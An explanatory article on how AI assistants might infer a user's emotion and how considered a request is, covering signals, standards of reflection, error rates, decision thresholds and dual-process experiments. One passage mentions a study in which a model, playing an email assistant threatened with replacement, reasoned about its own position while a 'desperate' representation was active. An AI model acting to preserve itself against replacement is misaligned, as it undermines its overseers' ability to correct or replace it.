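# Inferring a user's emotional state and reflectiveness from conversational signals

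## What a system tries to infer and which signals it uses

Inferring a user's state from conversation means estimating how they feel and how carefully they have thought about their request, based on what they type and when they type it. Researchers call the estimation of feelings "affect inference". How carefully a user has thought about a request matters because AI assistants now draft messages, give advice and act on users' behalf, so they can carry out a request within seconds, even if the user would have changed their mind by the next morning.

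A user might write to an assistant at 1:40 a.m., "Write my resignation email, I'm sending it tonight." The assistant could draft the email at once, draft it and suggest rereading it in the morning before sending it, or ask what happened. The best choice depends largely on whether the user has thought the decision through, and the message doesn't include that information.

### Four signals and their innocent explanations

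An assistant's evidence is the user's apparent emotion, the time of day, the phrasing and whatever it has kept of earlier conversations. People write tersely to software, so a request with no greeting or stated reason may not express the anger or despair a reader could see in it. The same user may ask for a packing list in the same tone.

A message sent at 1:40 a.m. suggests that the user is tired or cannot sleep. But the user could be a nurse for whom that is a normal time to do paperwork after a late shift, or a traveller whose account may still be set to their home time zone.

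A request with no trace of deliberation could come from someone who never deliberated or from someone who has finished. Here, the bare imperative and the word "tonight" look like urgency, and the user expresses no doubt and asks for no advice. But the user may have finished deliberating last week and signed a new contract, with only the resignation letter left to write because the notice period runs from the first of the month.

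Conversation history is also ambiguous. A user who has complained about a manager for three weeks may be getting angrier, or may have been thinking the problem through. If the history is empty, the user may still have talked the problem over with someone else, such as a spouse.

Combining the signals helps less than one might hope, because a single innocent cause can produce all of them. For example, a nurse who decided in March to resign after her last late shift could send a terse message late at night that mentions a deadline. Reasoning from a sign back to a mental process that is only one of its possible causes is called reverse inference. This is not always a mistake, but its strength depends on how much more often the sign occurs with that process than without it, which can't be determined from the message alone.

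### Emotion, reflectiveness and lasting conditions

The assistant could be trying to estimate any of three things from the resignation message, and they are easy to run together.

One thing a system tries to infer is the user's momentary emotion, or how they feel while typing. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated or calm the person is). For example, anger is unpleasant and activated, while contentment is pleasant and calm.

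A system also tries to infer how reflective a request is, or how considered rather than impulsive. A request is considered if the person made it after weighing what they themselves would count as relevant, whatever their mood at the time, and impulsive if they made it without doing so. Other definitions exist, but this one has the advantage of using the person's own standard, so a choice that looks foolish to everyone else can still count as considered.

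The last is a condition such as depression, which persists for weeks or longer even as the person's mood varies from day to day. Clinicians diagnose it from an interview and the patient's history. A single late-night message is very weak evidence for it.

A user's emotional state does not reliably show how carefully they have thought about a request. Suppose a woman asks for a resignation letter after her employer underpays her for the third time. She has spoken to her union, saved six months' wages and waited until the date she chose. Her messages are furious, but her request is considered. Now suppose a man comes home cheerful from dinner, reads an article about freelancing and asks for the same letter, politely and in full sentences. His request is impulsive, because his residence permit depends on his job and he hasn't thought of that, though he would consider it decisive if he did. A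 system that screened for anger would stop her request and let his through. A person with depression can also make either kind of request. Someone who has discussed with a doctor and a partner whether to leave a job that is making things worse has weighed the matter, and the diagnosis is no reason to treat the decision as a symptom.

Researchers check such estimates against either first-party labels, which are people's own reports of their state, or third-party labels, which are judgements by an outside reader or a model. Third-party labels are much easier to collect because they require only the text, but a system that matches them has learned how readers interpret messages, which may differ from how the writers felt. For reflectiveness, even first-party labels are unreliable if researchers collect them on the spot. The man with the residence permit, for example, would probably say he had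 thought about it. A report from the next day would be better, though people can regret a decision for reasons other than haste.

No published study appears to test directly whether a model can separate impulsive requests from considered ones. Most of the evidence therefore comes from work on related targets, especially emotion. The contrast between the angry woman and the cheerful man shows how far such evidence can mislead.

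### Why an assistant would want the distinction

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic calls the document a crucial part of training but concedes that the models' outputs may not always live up to it. The constitution lists five things for Claude to attend to in a request: the person's immediate desires, their final goals, the unstated standards an answer should meet, their autonomy and their wellbeing. Wellbeing includes long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests. If a user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code gets fixed, Claude "might notice this stress and consider whether to address it". Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection".

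The same pages limit what Claude may do with such observations. Askell and Carlsmith warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell Claude to ask when there is genuine ambiguity. They count it as a failure to be condescending about people's ability to make informed decisions, or to check in more often than a simple task requires. Users have a right to make decisions within their own life and purview, which plainly includes their job. In a parallel case, Claude may disagree with how a user wants a bug fixed but should then try to fix it that way. By the same reasoning, Claude could suggest to the user writing at 1:40 a.m. that they wait until morning, and should then write the email properly.

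OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, addresses the problem more directly in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argued in October 2026 that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values as well as specific instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage closest to the resignation case. There, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think more deliberately, and gives the example of a person who would, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise such points, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual view as "a decision the user has already made".

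Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and give little help with hard cases. The angry email is arguably one of these examples, because its description already includes the anger and the regret, and inferring them is most of the difficulty.

*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), a German trade-press account, summarises the revised Spec's new section on the use of history. The model should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference, should keep what a user said separate from what it has inferred, and should never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. For example, if a user once asked for help cooling down before replying to a colleague, that request does not justify slowing down every later email. These are aims, and KIberblick notes that OpenAI writes that its production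 models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### How an estimate arises

A developer can estimate a user's state in several ways, which differ in who sees the result and where the errors come from.

The most familiar method is a separate classifier, a model that scores a message or conversation for one target, such as distress. Engineers train it on labelled examples and choose a score above which the system acts. Developers already use such classifiers to detect signs of crisis. Any errors in the labels carry over into the classifier's scores. It takes less work to give the conversation to a general-purpose language model with a written instruction to label it, because this needs no training data. A developer can then change the target by editing a sentence, so it is easy to ask for "impulsiveness" without first deciding what would count as a correct answer.

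Account-level statistics cover a longer period. A company can record when a person usually writes, how often, at what length and on what subjects, and look for departures from that pattern. For the resignation message, this would at least help distinguish someone who regularly works at night from someone who has never written at that hour before, but the company would have to keep the records.

A language model can also learn to track emotion without anyone deciding to measure it. It learns by predicting text that people wrote, and information about the writer's emotional state makes prediction easier because an angry customer and a satisfied one will write different things. Training may therefore leave the model with internal representations of emotion that are active in every conversation, even when nobody has instructed it to label the user and it produces no label that anyone could inspect.

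### What Anthropic found inside one model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of such representations in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, on 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model and, for each emotion, averaged its internal activations, the numbers it computes at each token (a word or piece of a word). Subtracting the average across all emotions left one direction, or "emotion vector", for each word. Finally, they removed components that also varied in emotionally neutral text. The reading for an emotion at a given token is how strongly the model's activations line up with that emotion's vector.

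The vectors' main axis of variation correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the next correlated with arousal at 0.66, across the 45 emotions that also appeared in an earlier study of people. Serene and "reflective" states are at the calm end of the arousal axis, opposite angry and playful ones. "Reflective" here describes a quiet mood rather than careful thought, so a developer who used the axis to find considered requests would accept the cheerful man's request and reject the angry woman's.

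Results from a small test by Sofroniew and colleagues are consistent with a model representing the user's emotion separately from the emotion of its own reply. They wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ, including one from a user who calls the last answer useless and one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. They measured the model's emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the last token before the assistant's answer. The two sets of readings correlated at only 0.11. The reading just before the answer predicted the answer's emotional tone better (0.87) than the reading on the user's message did (0.59). In all eight cases the "loving" vector rose between the two points, which the researchers interpret as the model preparing a caring reply.

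A vector's activation on the user's words may not reflect what the user feels. In another test, the user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector rose on the user's words, even though the user is cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation. That assessment is useful for safety, perhaps more useful than the user's mood, but it is wrong as an inference about the user's emotion. A resignation email could produce the same error if the model associates quitting a job with fear.

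The vectors are also local, in that they encode the emotion relevant to the current text and do not track one person through a conversation. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, describes how the "desperate" vector was active while the model read a fictional executive's pleading emails. The vector was active again when the model, playing an email assistant threatened with replacement, reasoned about its own position. The model can still infer a person's state by looking back over earlier tokens, but a developer who wanted to track the user's mood would have to work out whose emotion each reading belongs to.

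*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, which is that success at reading emotions out of a model may depend a good deal on vocabulary. Its example is a story about a desperate man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife. The story never uses the word "desperate", but it is full of words that tend to occur near it. Repeating the procedure on new stories, the paper found that averaged static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context, could also identify the emotion, even on new topics. Directions taken from the stories did better than vectors for the emotion words alone, but the word vectors recovered a substantial share. The objection does not affect other results, in particular the experiments in which Sofroniew and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by artificially strengthening a vector.

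The study is good evidence that a model represents emotions without being instructed to. But the emotion labels came from stories the model wrote on request, and no real user reported how they felt, so the study doesn't measure how often those representations are right about a person.

### Counting the errors

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels, such as those from two readers or from a reader and the user, agree beyond chance. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For a system that gives scores, the AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random true case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The story directions in *World Properties without World Models* had AUROCs 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the word vectors.

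The threshold a developer sets affects how often the system makes two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when the system flags someone who is not in the target state. Flagging the nurse's planned resignation as impulsive would be an example. A false negative occurs when the system misses someone who is in that state, like the man with the residence permit. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

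Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, matters most to someone who has just received a flag. It depends on the base rate, or how common the target state is among all requests or users. If few resignation emails are impulsive, even a system with high sensitivity and specificity can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

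## Theory: what makes a request considered and what error rates imply

Calculating sensitivity, specificity and precision requires knowing which requests were impulsive. A blood test can settle whether someone has diabetes, but no comparable test shows whether a request for a resignation email was impulsive, so researchers have to choose a standard before they can count errors. They have at least four options: the thinking that came before the request, the person's endorsement at the time, their endorsement after a delay, and the stability of the wish across occasions.

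### Four standards for a considered request

The standard of prior thought depends only on what the person weighed before making the request. The furious woman's request is considered by this standard, and the cheerful man's is impulsive. This is closest to the ordinary meaning of "considered", but an assistant can seldom observe what someone thought beforehand.

The standard also has a gap, because a request can meet it while contradicting the user's own conclusion. For example, a hospital doctor might spend months weighing whether to leave, conclude that she should stay, and then ask for a resignation letter after a terrible shift. Her request passes because she has done the weighing.

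Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) helps explain why a considered request may show no trace of thought. People have limited time to deliberate, so they settle some questions in advance and tend not to reconsider them unless something important changes. The nurse who decided in March is carrying out a plan, rather than deliberating, when she writes after her last late shift, and she has probably arranged other things around that plan. Asking her whether she is sure reopens a question she had good reason to settle.

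A different test, endorsement at the time, is whether the person stands behind the request while making it. Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which distinguishes wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. His example is an addict who craves a drug but wishes he would not act on the craving. The doctor's request fails the test because she similarly wishes she did not want to leave, while the cheerful man's passes because he is delighted with his idea. An assistant can apply this test with a single question, but the person will answer it in the same mood in which they made the request. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a higher-order desire is only one more desire, with no obvious authority over the others. People can also form higher-order desires in a hurry.

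Asking again the next day, or a month later, gives the mood time to pass. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both appeal to what a person would endorse or regret on reflection, and a delayed answer is about the closest thing to that we can record. But the delayed answer also depends on luck. If the furious woman's new employer goes bankrupt within the month, she may wish she had stayed, even though she overlooked nothing she could have known. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) treats regret as what a user lost by following a recommendation, which is a sensible way to judge an outcome but doesn't work well for judging how carefully someone chose.

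The length of the delay matters too, and there may be no right length. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit has a reward of 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, in this case by dividing each reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. Beforehand, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Their preference has reversed only because they are one step further along. Skalse and Abate point out that with such preferences, it is no longer clear what makes one course of action better than another. Resigning can have the same structure,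 because the awkward conversation and the weeks without pay come before the benefit, so someone might endorse the decision on Sunday, reject it on Monday morning and endorse it again in the summer.

A request is stable if the person would make it again on other occasions, at other hours and in other moods. This criterion suits habits such as eating or spending. But people usually resign from a given job once, so researchers would have to ask about the wish repeatedly before anyone acted on it, and their choice of occasions would affect the result. For example, a man might ask for a resignation letter every Sunday night without ever thinking the matter through, and be glad by Monday lunchtime that he didn't send it. Researchers who asked him only on Sunday nights would conclude that his wish was stable.

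### One system, four accuracy figures

The table shows how the four standards apply to these four people if the furious woman's new employer fails, the doctor is happier a month after leaving, and researchers question the last man only on Sundays.

| Who asks for the letter | Prior thought | Endorsement at the time | Endorsement a month later | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furious woman with a plan | considered | considered | impulsive | considered |
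| Cheerful man who forgot his permit | impulsive | considered | impulsive | impulsive |
| Doctor who had decided to stay | considered | impulsive | considered | impulsive |
| Man who asks every Sunday | impulsive | considered | impulsive | considered |

Suppose a system flags the two men as impulsive and leaves the two women alone. Its accuracy is 100% if the standard is prior thought, but 25% if the standard is endorsement at the time, because it is then right only about the furious woman. It is 75% for endorsement a month later and 50% for stability. If a company announced that its model detected impulsive requests with 90% accuracy, nobody could check the claim or compare it with a rival's until the company said which standard it had used and when it had questioned people.

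For an assistant deciding how to handle a resignation email, prior thought seems the best target. Under this standard, bad luck does not count against a request and high spirits do not count in its favour. Also requiring the request to match the conclusion the person reached would cover the doctor's case. Prior thought is also the hardest standard to label. Researchers could ask people the next day what they had taken into account and whether anything they had missed would have changed their minds, which would be more informative than asking whether they regretted the request.

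### Recovering reflective preferences from behaviour

Online platforms have far more records of behaviour than answers to questions, and some economists and computer scientists have tried to infer from behaviour what people want on reflection. A common method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers the rewards that would explain a person's actions. The method requires an assumption about how people turn wants into actions. The simplest assumption, that people do what they want, is risky on a busy platform. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms trained on them learn reactive rather than reflective behaviour.

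Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot supply a better assumption. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. A user who asks for a resignation letter might want to leave and be acting sensibly, or might want to stay but reliably do the opposite of what they want. Both explanations predict the same actions, so more observation doesn't help. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because reversing both the wants and the planner gives an explanation of about the same complexity. They conclude that an algorithm needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong,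 which it cannot deduce from observations.

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, takes such an assumption from psychology. In this picture a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2 each have their own rewards, r₁ and r₂, and a person chooses the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ(r₁(b) − r₁(a))

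where b is the action System 1 likes best and ψ is the cost of self-control. Peysakhovich's example is a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. For System 1 the donut is worth 1 and the kale 0, while for System 2 they are worth −1 and 1. The donut's overall value is then −1 and the kale's is 1 − ψ, so the dieter picks the kale only if ψ is no more than 2. If the snack is for tomorrow, the limit is higher, because System 1 discounts the future more steeply. With the discount factors in Peysakhovich's simulations, 0.6 for System 1 and 0.99 for System 2, it would be 3.3. A dieter with a ψ of 3 would eat the donut today and order kale for tomorrow.

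Peysakhovich simulated agents of this kind moving around a grid that contained both snacks. Agents that started close to the donut ate it, while those that started in a far corner detoured around it to reach the kale. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes one consistent set of wants, inferred that the agents liked donuts. An assistant relying on that inference would have offered them more. Fitting the correct two-system model instead showed that only System 1 liked donuts. Detours are useful evidence because people have a reason to avoid a temptation if they expect to give in to it and would rather not. A user who says, "Don't let me send emails after midnight," provides the same kind of evidence.

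The method needs the right model of how the two systems interact. Peysakhovich tried two versions, and one gave wrong answers about agents built on the other. The method also has to assume that System 2's rewards are the person's true ones, which no number of detours could establish.

A single session on a platform reveals less still. In the model that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, propose, a user scrolls through a feed. After each item, System 2 wants to continue with probability q. System 1 finds an item irresistible with probability p, and the user then moves on to the next one whether or not System 2 has had enough. Items are worth v on average while System 2 is still interested, and each takes time worth W. For a user who visits at all, the expected results are

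session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take v = 2.5 and W = 1. If q is 0.9 and p is 0, the user looks at ten items on average and gains 15. If q is 0.8 and p is 5/6, the user also looks at ten items on average but gains only 2.5, because half the session came after System 2 wanted to stop. The platform can measure the session's length but not its benefit, so it can't tell the two users apart. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and has to decide whether to refill it.

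Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting other evidence. A platform can survey users about whether a session was worthwhile, or it can suggest a break and see who leaves. Users who still want more will tend to continue, while many who stayed on impulse will leave. An assistant could test a request in a similar way by asking a question before it drafts a resignation letter, although some people would drop a considered request out of irritation. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat System 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences.

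Return visits are another possible source of evidence. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, model the rate at which a user comes back to a platform at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s)))

where the sum runs over all earlier visits s. Here μ is the user's background rate of visiting. The α terms measure how strongly an earlier visit encourages another, through impulse (α₁) or through usefulness (α₂), and the β terms measure how quickly each effect fades. Recovery depends on the assumption that impulse fades faster, so that β₁ is larger than β₂. A burst of visits that soon dies away then points to impulse, and a slower decline points to usefulness. On synthetic data with β₁ at 4 and β₂ at 1, the method separated the two well. When the rates were equal, its estimates of what tempted the user and what benefited them were very poor.

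That assumption is plausible for clickbait but much less plausible for a lasting compulsion, which Agarwal and colleagues leave out of the model. The method also needs a lot of data. To test the effect of the fading rates, they used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, or about a million visits by one simulated user. They suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but the estimate would then describe the group rather than any one person in it.

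*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) uses different data, namely how often a person chooses each option from every possible pair and trio. In its model, there is a fixed probability that the person deliberates and picks the best option. Otherwise, they choose at random in proportion to each option's automatic appeal. In one example, the person deliberates a fifth of the time, and the best of four options has a third of the appeal of each of the others. The person chooses it 40% of the time from any pair and 31% of the time from any trio, less often than each rival. But its odds against each rival improve when a third option is added, because the added option reduces how often the other two are chosen automatically but not how often the best one is chosen deliberately. Masatlioglu and Vu can use such changes to recover the ranking the person would give on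 reflection.

These methods are all hard to apply to the resignation email because they use repeated observations to estimate a person's general tendencies, whereas the assistant needs to know about one request. They also still require a choice between standards. Treating System 2 as the true self is one such choice, and a survey after the session is a form of delayed endorsement. However, the methods rightly avoid using response speed as evidence, because a quick choice may simply be an easy one.

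### What a flag is worth at different base rates

Suppose a developer has settled on a standard and built a system that meets it fairly well, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. An assistant using the system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 2% are impulsive. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

The system flags 16,000 of the 20,000 impulsive requests and misses 4,000. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 980,000 considered requests, which is 98,000. Only 16,000 of its 114,000 flags are correct, a precision of 14%.

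If 20% of requests are impulsive, the same system makes 160,000 correct flags and 80,000 false ones, and its precision rises to 67%. In a test set with equal numbers of impulsive and considered requests, its precision would be 89%. A developer who saw only that test could greatly overestimate the system's precision after release.

The problem is hard to see from overall accuracy. At the 2% base rate, the system classifies 89.8% of requests correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 98% correctly.

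The system flags 80% of impulsive requests and 10% of considered ones, so a flag is eight times as likely for an impulsive request. This ratio is the strength of the reverse inference. At a 2% base rate, the odds that a request is impulsive start at 1 to 49, and a flag raises them to 8 to 49, a probability of 14%. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise the odds to 64 to 49, or 57%. But a late hour and terse wording often have a common cause, as they do for the nurse, and then the second signal adds much less.

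When impulsive requests are rare, better specificity raises precision more than better sensitivity does. Catching every impulsive request would raise precision only from 14% to 17%. For half the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the developer would need a specificity of about 98.4%. The developer could instead run the system only where impulsive requests are more common. They might be more common among resignation emails written at night, but someone would have to measure the base rate there first.

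### When a flag justifies acting

Whether 14% is too low depends on what the assistant does next. Call the loss from intervening on a considered request L_FP, and the loss from failing to intervene on an impulsive one L_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing. If P is the probability that the request is impulsive, intervening has an expected loss of (1 − P) × L_FP, and holding back has an expected loss of P × L_FN. Intervening is better when

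P > L_FP / (L_FP + L_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it falls to 10%. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives a general treatment of decisions in which some errors are worse than others. Horvitz's earlier *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied similar reasoning to LookOut, a program for scheduling and managing meetings, and treated asking the user as a third option besides acting and doing nothing.

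Both losses depend on how the assistant responds. Suppose it can ask a one-line question, such as "Do you want this ready to send tonight, or as a draft for the morning?" Let the annoyance of an unnecessary question be 1 unit and the harm of an impulsive resignation be 100. If the question prevents one in five impulsive resignations, failing to ask when the resignation is impulsive loses 20 units on average, and the threshold probability for asking is 1/21, or about 5%. These numbers are also invented, but the comparison does not depend on their exact size.

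When the system is wrong, refusing does more damage than asking the question. The user has to write the letter herself at 1:40 a.m. and may miss the date on which her notice period should start, a loss we can set at 40 units. Suppose a refusal prevents three impulsive resignations in five, since some people will write their own letters anyway. Failing to refuse an impulsive request then loses 60 units, and the threshold for refusing is 40/(40 + 60), or 40%. A flag that is right 14% of the time therefore justifies asking the question but not refusing.

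The same holds across the million requests, if every request is as serious as a resignation. Asking all 114,000 flagged users the question would cause 98,000 units of annoyance and prevent 320,000 units of harm. Refusing them all would cause 3.92 million units of harm and prevent 960,000.

At a precision of 67%, a refusal would also be better than doing nothing. On these figures it would be better than the question too, since that requires only a probability above about 49%. Someone who finds a refusal at 67% unacceptable may think the loss from a refusal is greater than 40 units, or may reject the idea that a sum of losses can decide what an adult does with their own job.

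If the response causes little enough annoyance, the system may not be needed. At the 20% base rate, 40,000 of the 760,000 unflagged requests (5.3%) are impulsive. This is slightly above the threshold for the question, so the assistant could simply ask everyone. At the 2% base rate, under 0.5% of unflagged requests are impulsive, so the flag helps the assistant decide when to ask. In practice, the annoyance would rise above 1 unit for someone who saw the question every day, and the threshold would rise with it.

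The rule also needs P to be a real probability. A classifier's score of 0.14 means a 14% chance only if about 14% of requests with that score are impulsive, and a language model that just answers "impulsive" gives no probability. To check this, a developer needs labelled requests, and the labels depend on the standard for what counts as considered. If the developer switched the standard from prior thought to endorsement at the time, the cheerful man's message would keep its score, but his request would count as considered.

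## Laboratory experiments on speed, wording and time of day

An assistant can observe how quickly someone replies, how they word a request and when they send it. Laboratory experiments can help show how much these signals reveal, because experimenters can choose the options people face, tell them to hurry or take their time, and assign them to a morning or night session.

### Speed and the difficulty of a choice

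Dual-process theories divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slower, deliberate System 2. Concluding that a choice was intuitive because it was fast is a reverse inference. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, argue that this inference fails because response time also depends on how hard the choice is. People take longest when two options seem about equally good, and they speed up as one becomes clearly better.

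In one of their data sets, 41 people chose repeatedly between $25 now and a larger sum later. The researchers assumed hyperbolic discounting, as in the gym example, so that x dollars in t days are worth x/(1 + kt), and a higher k means steeper discounting. An offer of $40 in 60 days is worth exactly $25 to someone with a k of 0.01, so the choice is hard and should be slow. The offer is worth only $10 to someone with a k of 0.05, who should quickly take the money now. It is worth about $38 to someone with a k of 0.001, who should agree to wait just as quickly.

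Over all 216 choices, participants chose the immediate $25 about half the time, and immediate and delayed choices took about equally long (1.17 and 1.23 seconds). Krajbich and colleagues then looked only at the 140 choices in which the immediate money was relatively attractive. In these, immediate choices were reliably faster (1.15 seconds against 1.26). This difference, which could suggest that impatience is impulsive, disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the two options were in value for each person. People were slow when they chose against their usual preference, whether that preference was for the immediate money or for waiting.

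The same thing happened when 25 people divided money between themselves and a stranger. Selfish choices were faster than generous ones (2.82 seconds versus 3.10), but participants chose selfishly 64% of the time, so more of the easy choices were selfish. When the difference in value between the options was the same, selfish and generous choices took equally long.

Krajbich and colleagues also showed that they could produce either result on purpose. They gave each of 175 students 40 units of money and let them keep it or contribute to a group of four. Every unit contributed paid each member, including the contributor, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, and each student made one decision at each rate.

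| Payment to each member per unit | Average contribution | Faster half of students | Slower half of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

An observer who saw only the 0.3 version might conclude that people are selfish by instinct and generous on reflection, but the same students' choices in the 0.9 version suggest the opposite. The middle version repeated a well-known experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who had found that people who decided faster gave more. In this repeat, faster people gave slightly less, though the difference could be due to chance.

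*Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation* (2016) found that in repeated games, cooperating is faster than defecting in cooperative groups and slower in uncooperative ones. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions and weak social heuristics* (2021) compared two versions of a group dilemma. Among decisions made within five seconds, contributions were 13.5 percentage points higher in one version than in the other, but among decisions that took over ten seconds, the gap was only 1.4 points. If this carries over to assistants, a user's quick answer to "Shall I send it?" may depend a good deal on how the assistant phrased the question.

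A slow answer is not a reliable sign of reflection either. Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, report seven studies of people choosing whether to help others at a cost to themselves. People took longer to choose middling contributions than very selfish or very generous ones, and increasing the conflict between their motives slowed them down. Encouraging people to rely on intuition made them more cooperative but didn't change how conflicted they felt, so feeling torn and reflecting seem to differ. A user who takes ten minutes to answer the assistant may be torn without having considered anything new, or may have been doing something else.

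In a commentary on Krajbich and colleagues' article, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) agree that it is a fallacy to call an answer intuitive because it was fast, but they point out that many dual-process theorists also reject that inference. They argue that response times can still be informative if experimenters manipulate the conflict between two answers. In one such problem, Paul's description fits a doctor, but he belongs to a group that is 99.5% nurses. In an earlier experiment by De Neys and Glumicic, people who went with the description took about five seconds longer when the numbers contradicted it than when the two agreed. People who went with the numbers also slowed down. Pennycook and colleagues interpret the delay as deliberation triggered by the conflict.

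They concede that a single-process model could explain this delay as well, but they think another result is harder for such a model to explain. Making the group less lopsided changed how long people took to give the answer suggested by the description, but not the answer suggested by the numbers. The theoretical dispute is still open. In practice, though, these inferences rely on comparing two versions of a problem that differ only in whether they contain a conflict, and an assistant has only one version of the resignation message.

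### Whether intuition and deliberation are separate modes

A developer who drops speed and looks for some other sign of which mode produced a request is assuming that there are two modes with different signs. Forst and Glöckner (2026) tested this assumption in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*. Each of their 128 participants made 60 choices between two hypothetical stocks. Four experts rated each stock as good or bad, and participants could see how often each expert had been right before. The researchers told 67 participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to decide consciously and take their time.

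The intuitive group took an average of 5.6 seconds per choice and the deliberate group 9.2, so the instructions worked. The intuitive group chose the statistically best answer 87% of the time and the deliberate group 91%. Forst and Glöckner then tested which of several models best fitted each person's choices, response times and confidence. Some were step-by-step rules, such as following the most accurate expert who distinguishes between the stocks. Another was a network in which the pieces of evidence and the two options strengthen or weaken one another until one option dominates.

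The network model fitted best for 59% of participants, and the mix of best-fitting models did not differ reliably between the groups. The network predicted choices, times and confidence better in the deliberate group, whereas it should have fitted that group worse if deliberating meant switching to explicit rules. Forst and Glöckner caution that this doesn't prove the underlying processes are identical, since other models or tasks might reveal a difference. The sample was also too small to reliably detect a shift in strategy that was less than medium-sized.

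Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, found a similar pattern when they compared people instead of instructions. They gave 249 people the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. High scorers made better choices in other tasks, but the same network model best explained the choices of high and low scorers. Glöckner and Jekel note that even on the test itself, earlier work found a correlation of only 0.18 between taking longer and being right.

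In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) criticises the assumption that some answers are available only through deliberation. He cites experiments in which people answer each problem twice, first under time pressure, often while memorising something else, and then with as much time as they like. People whose final answer is correct have usually given the same answer the first time. He also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which restricting deliberation reduced accuracy from 62% to 52%, so most of the correct answers did not need deliberation.

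De Neys acknowledges that some participants may have deliberated a little even under pressure. Dual-process theory specifies no number of seconds at which intuition ends, so its defenders can always say the deadline was too generous. He also questions how people would know when to start deliberating. If only deliberation could produce the better answer, they would have to deliberate before they could notice that their intuition conflicted with it. He therefore proposes that intuition can often generate both answers. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, go further and see little reason to keep the distinction between intuition and deliberation.

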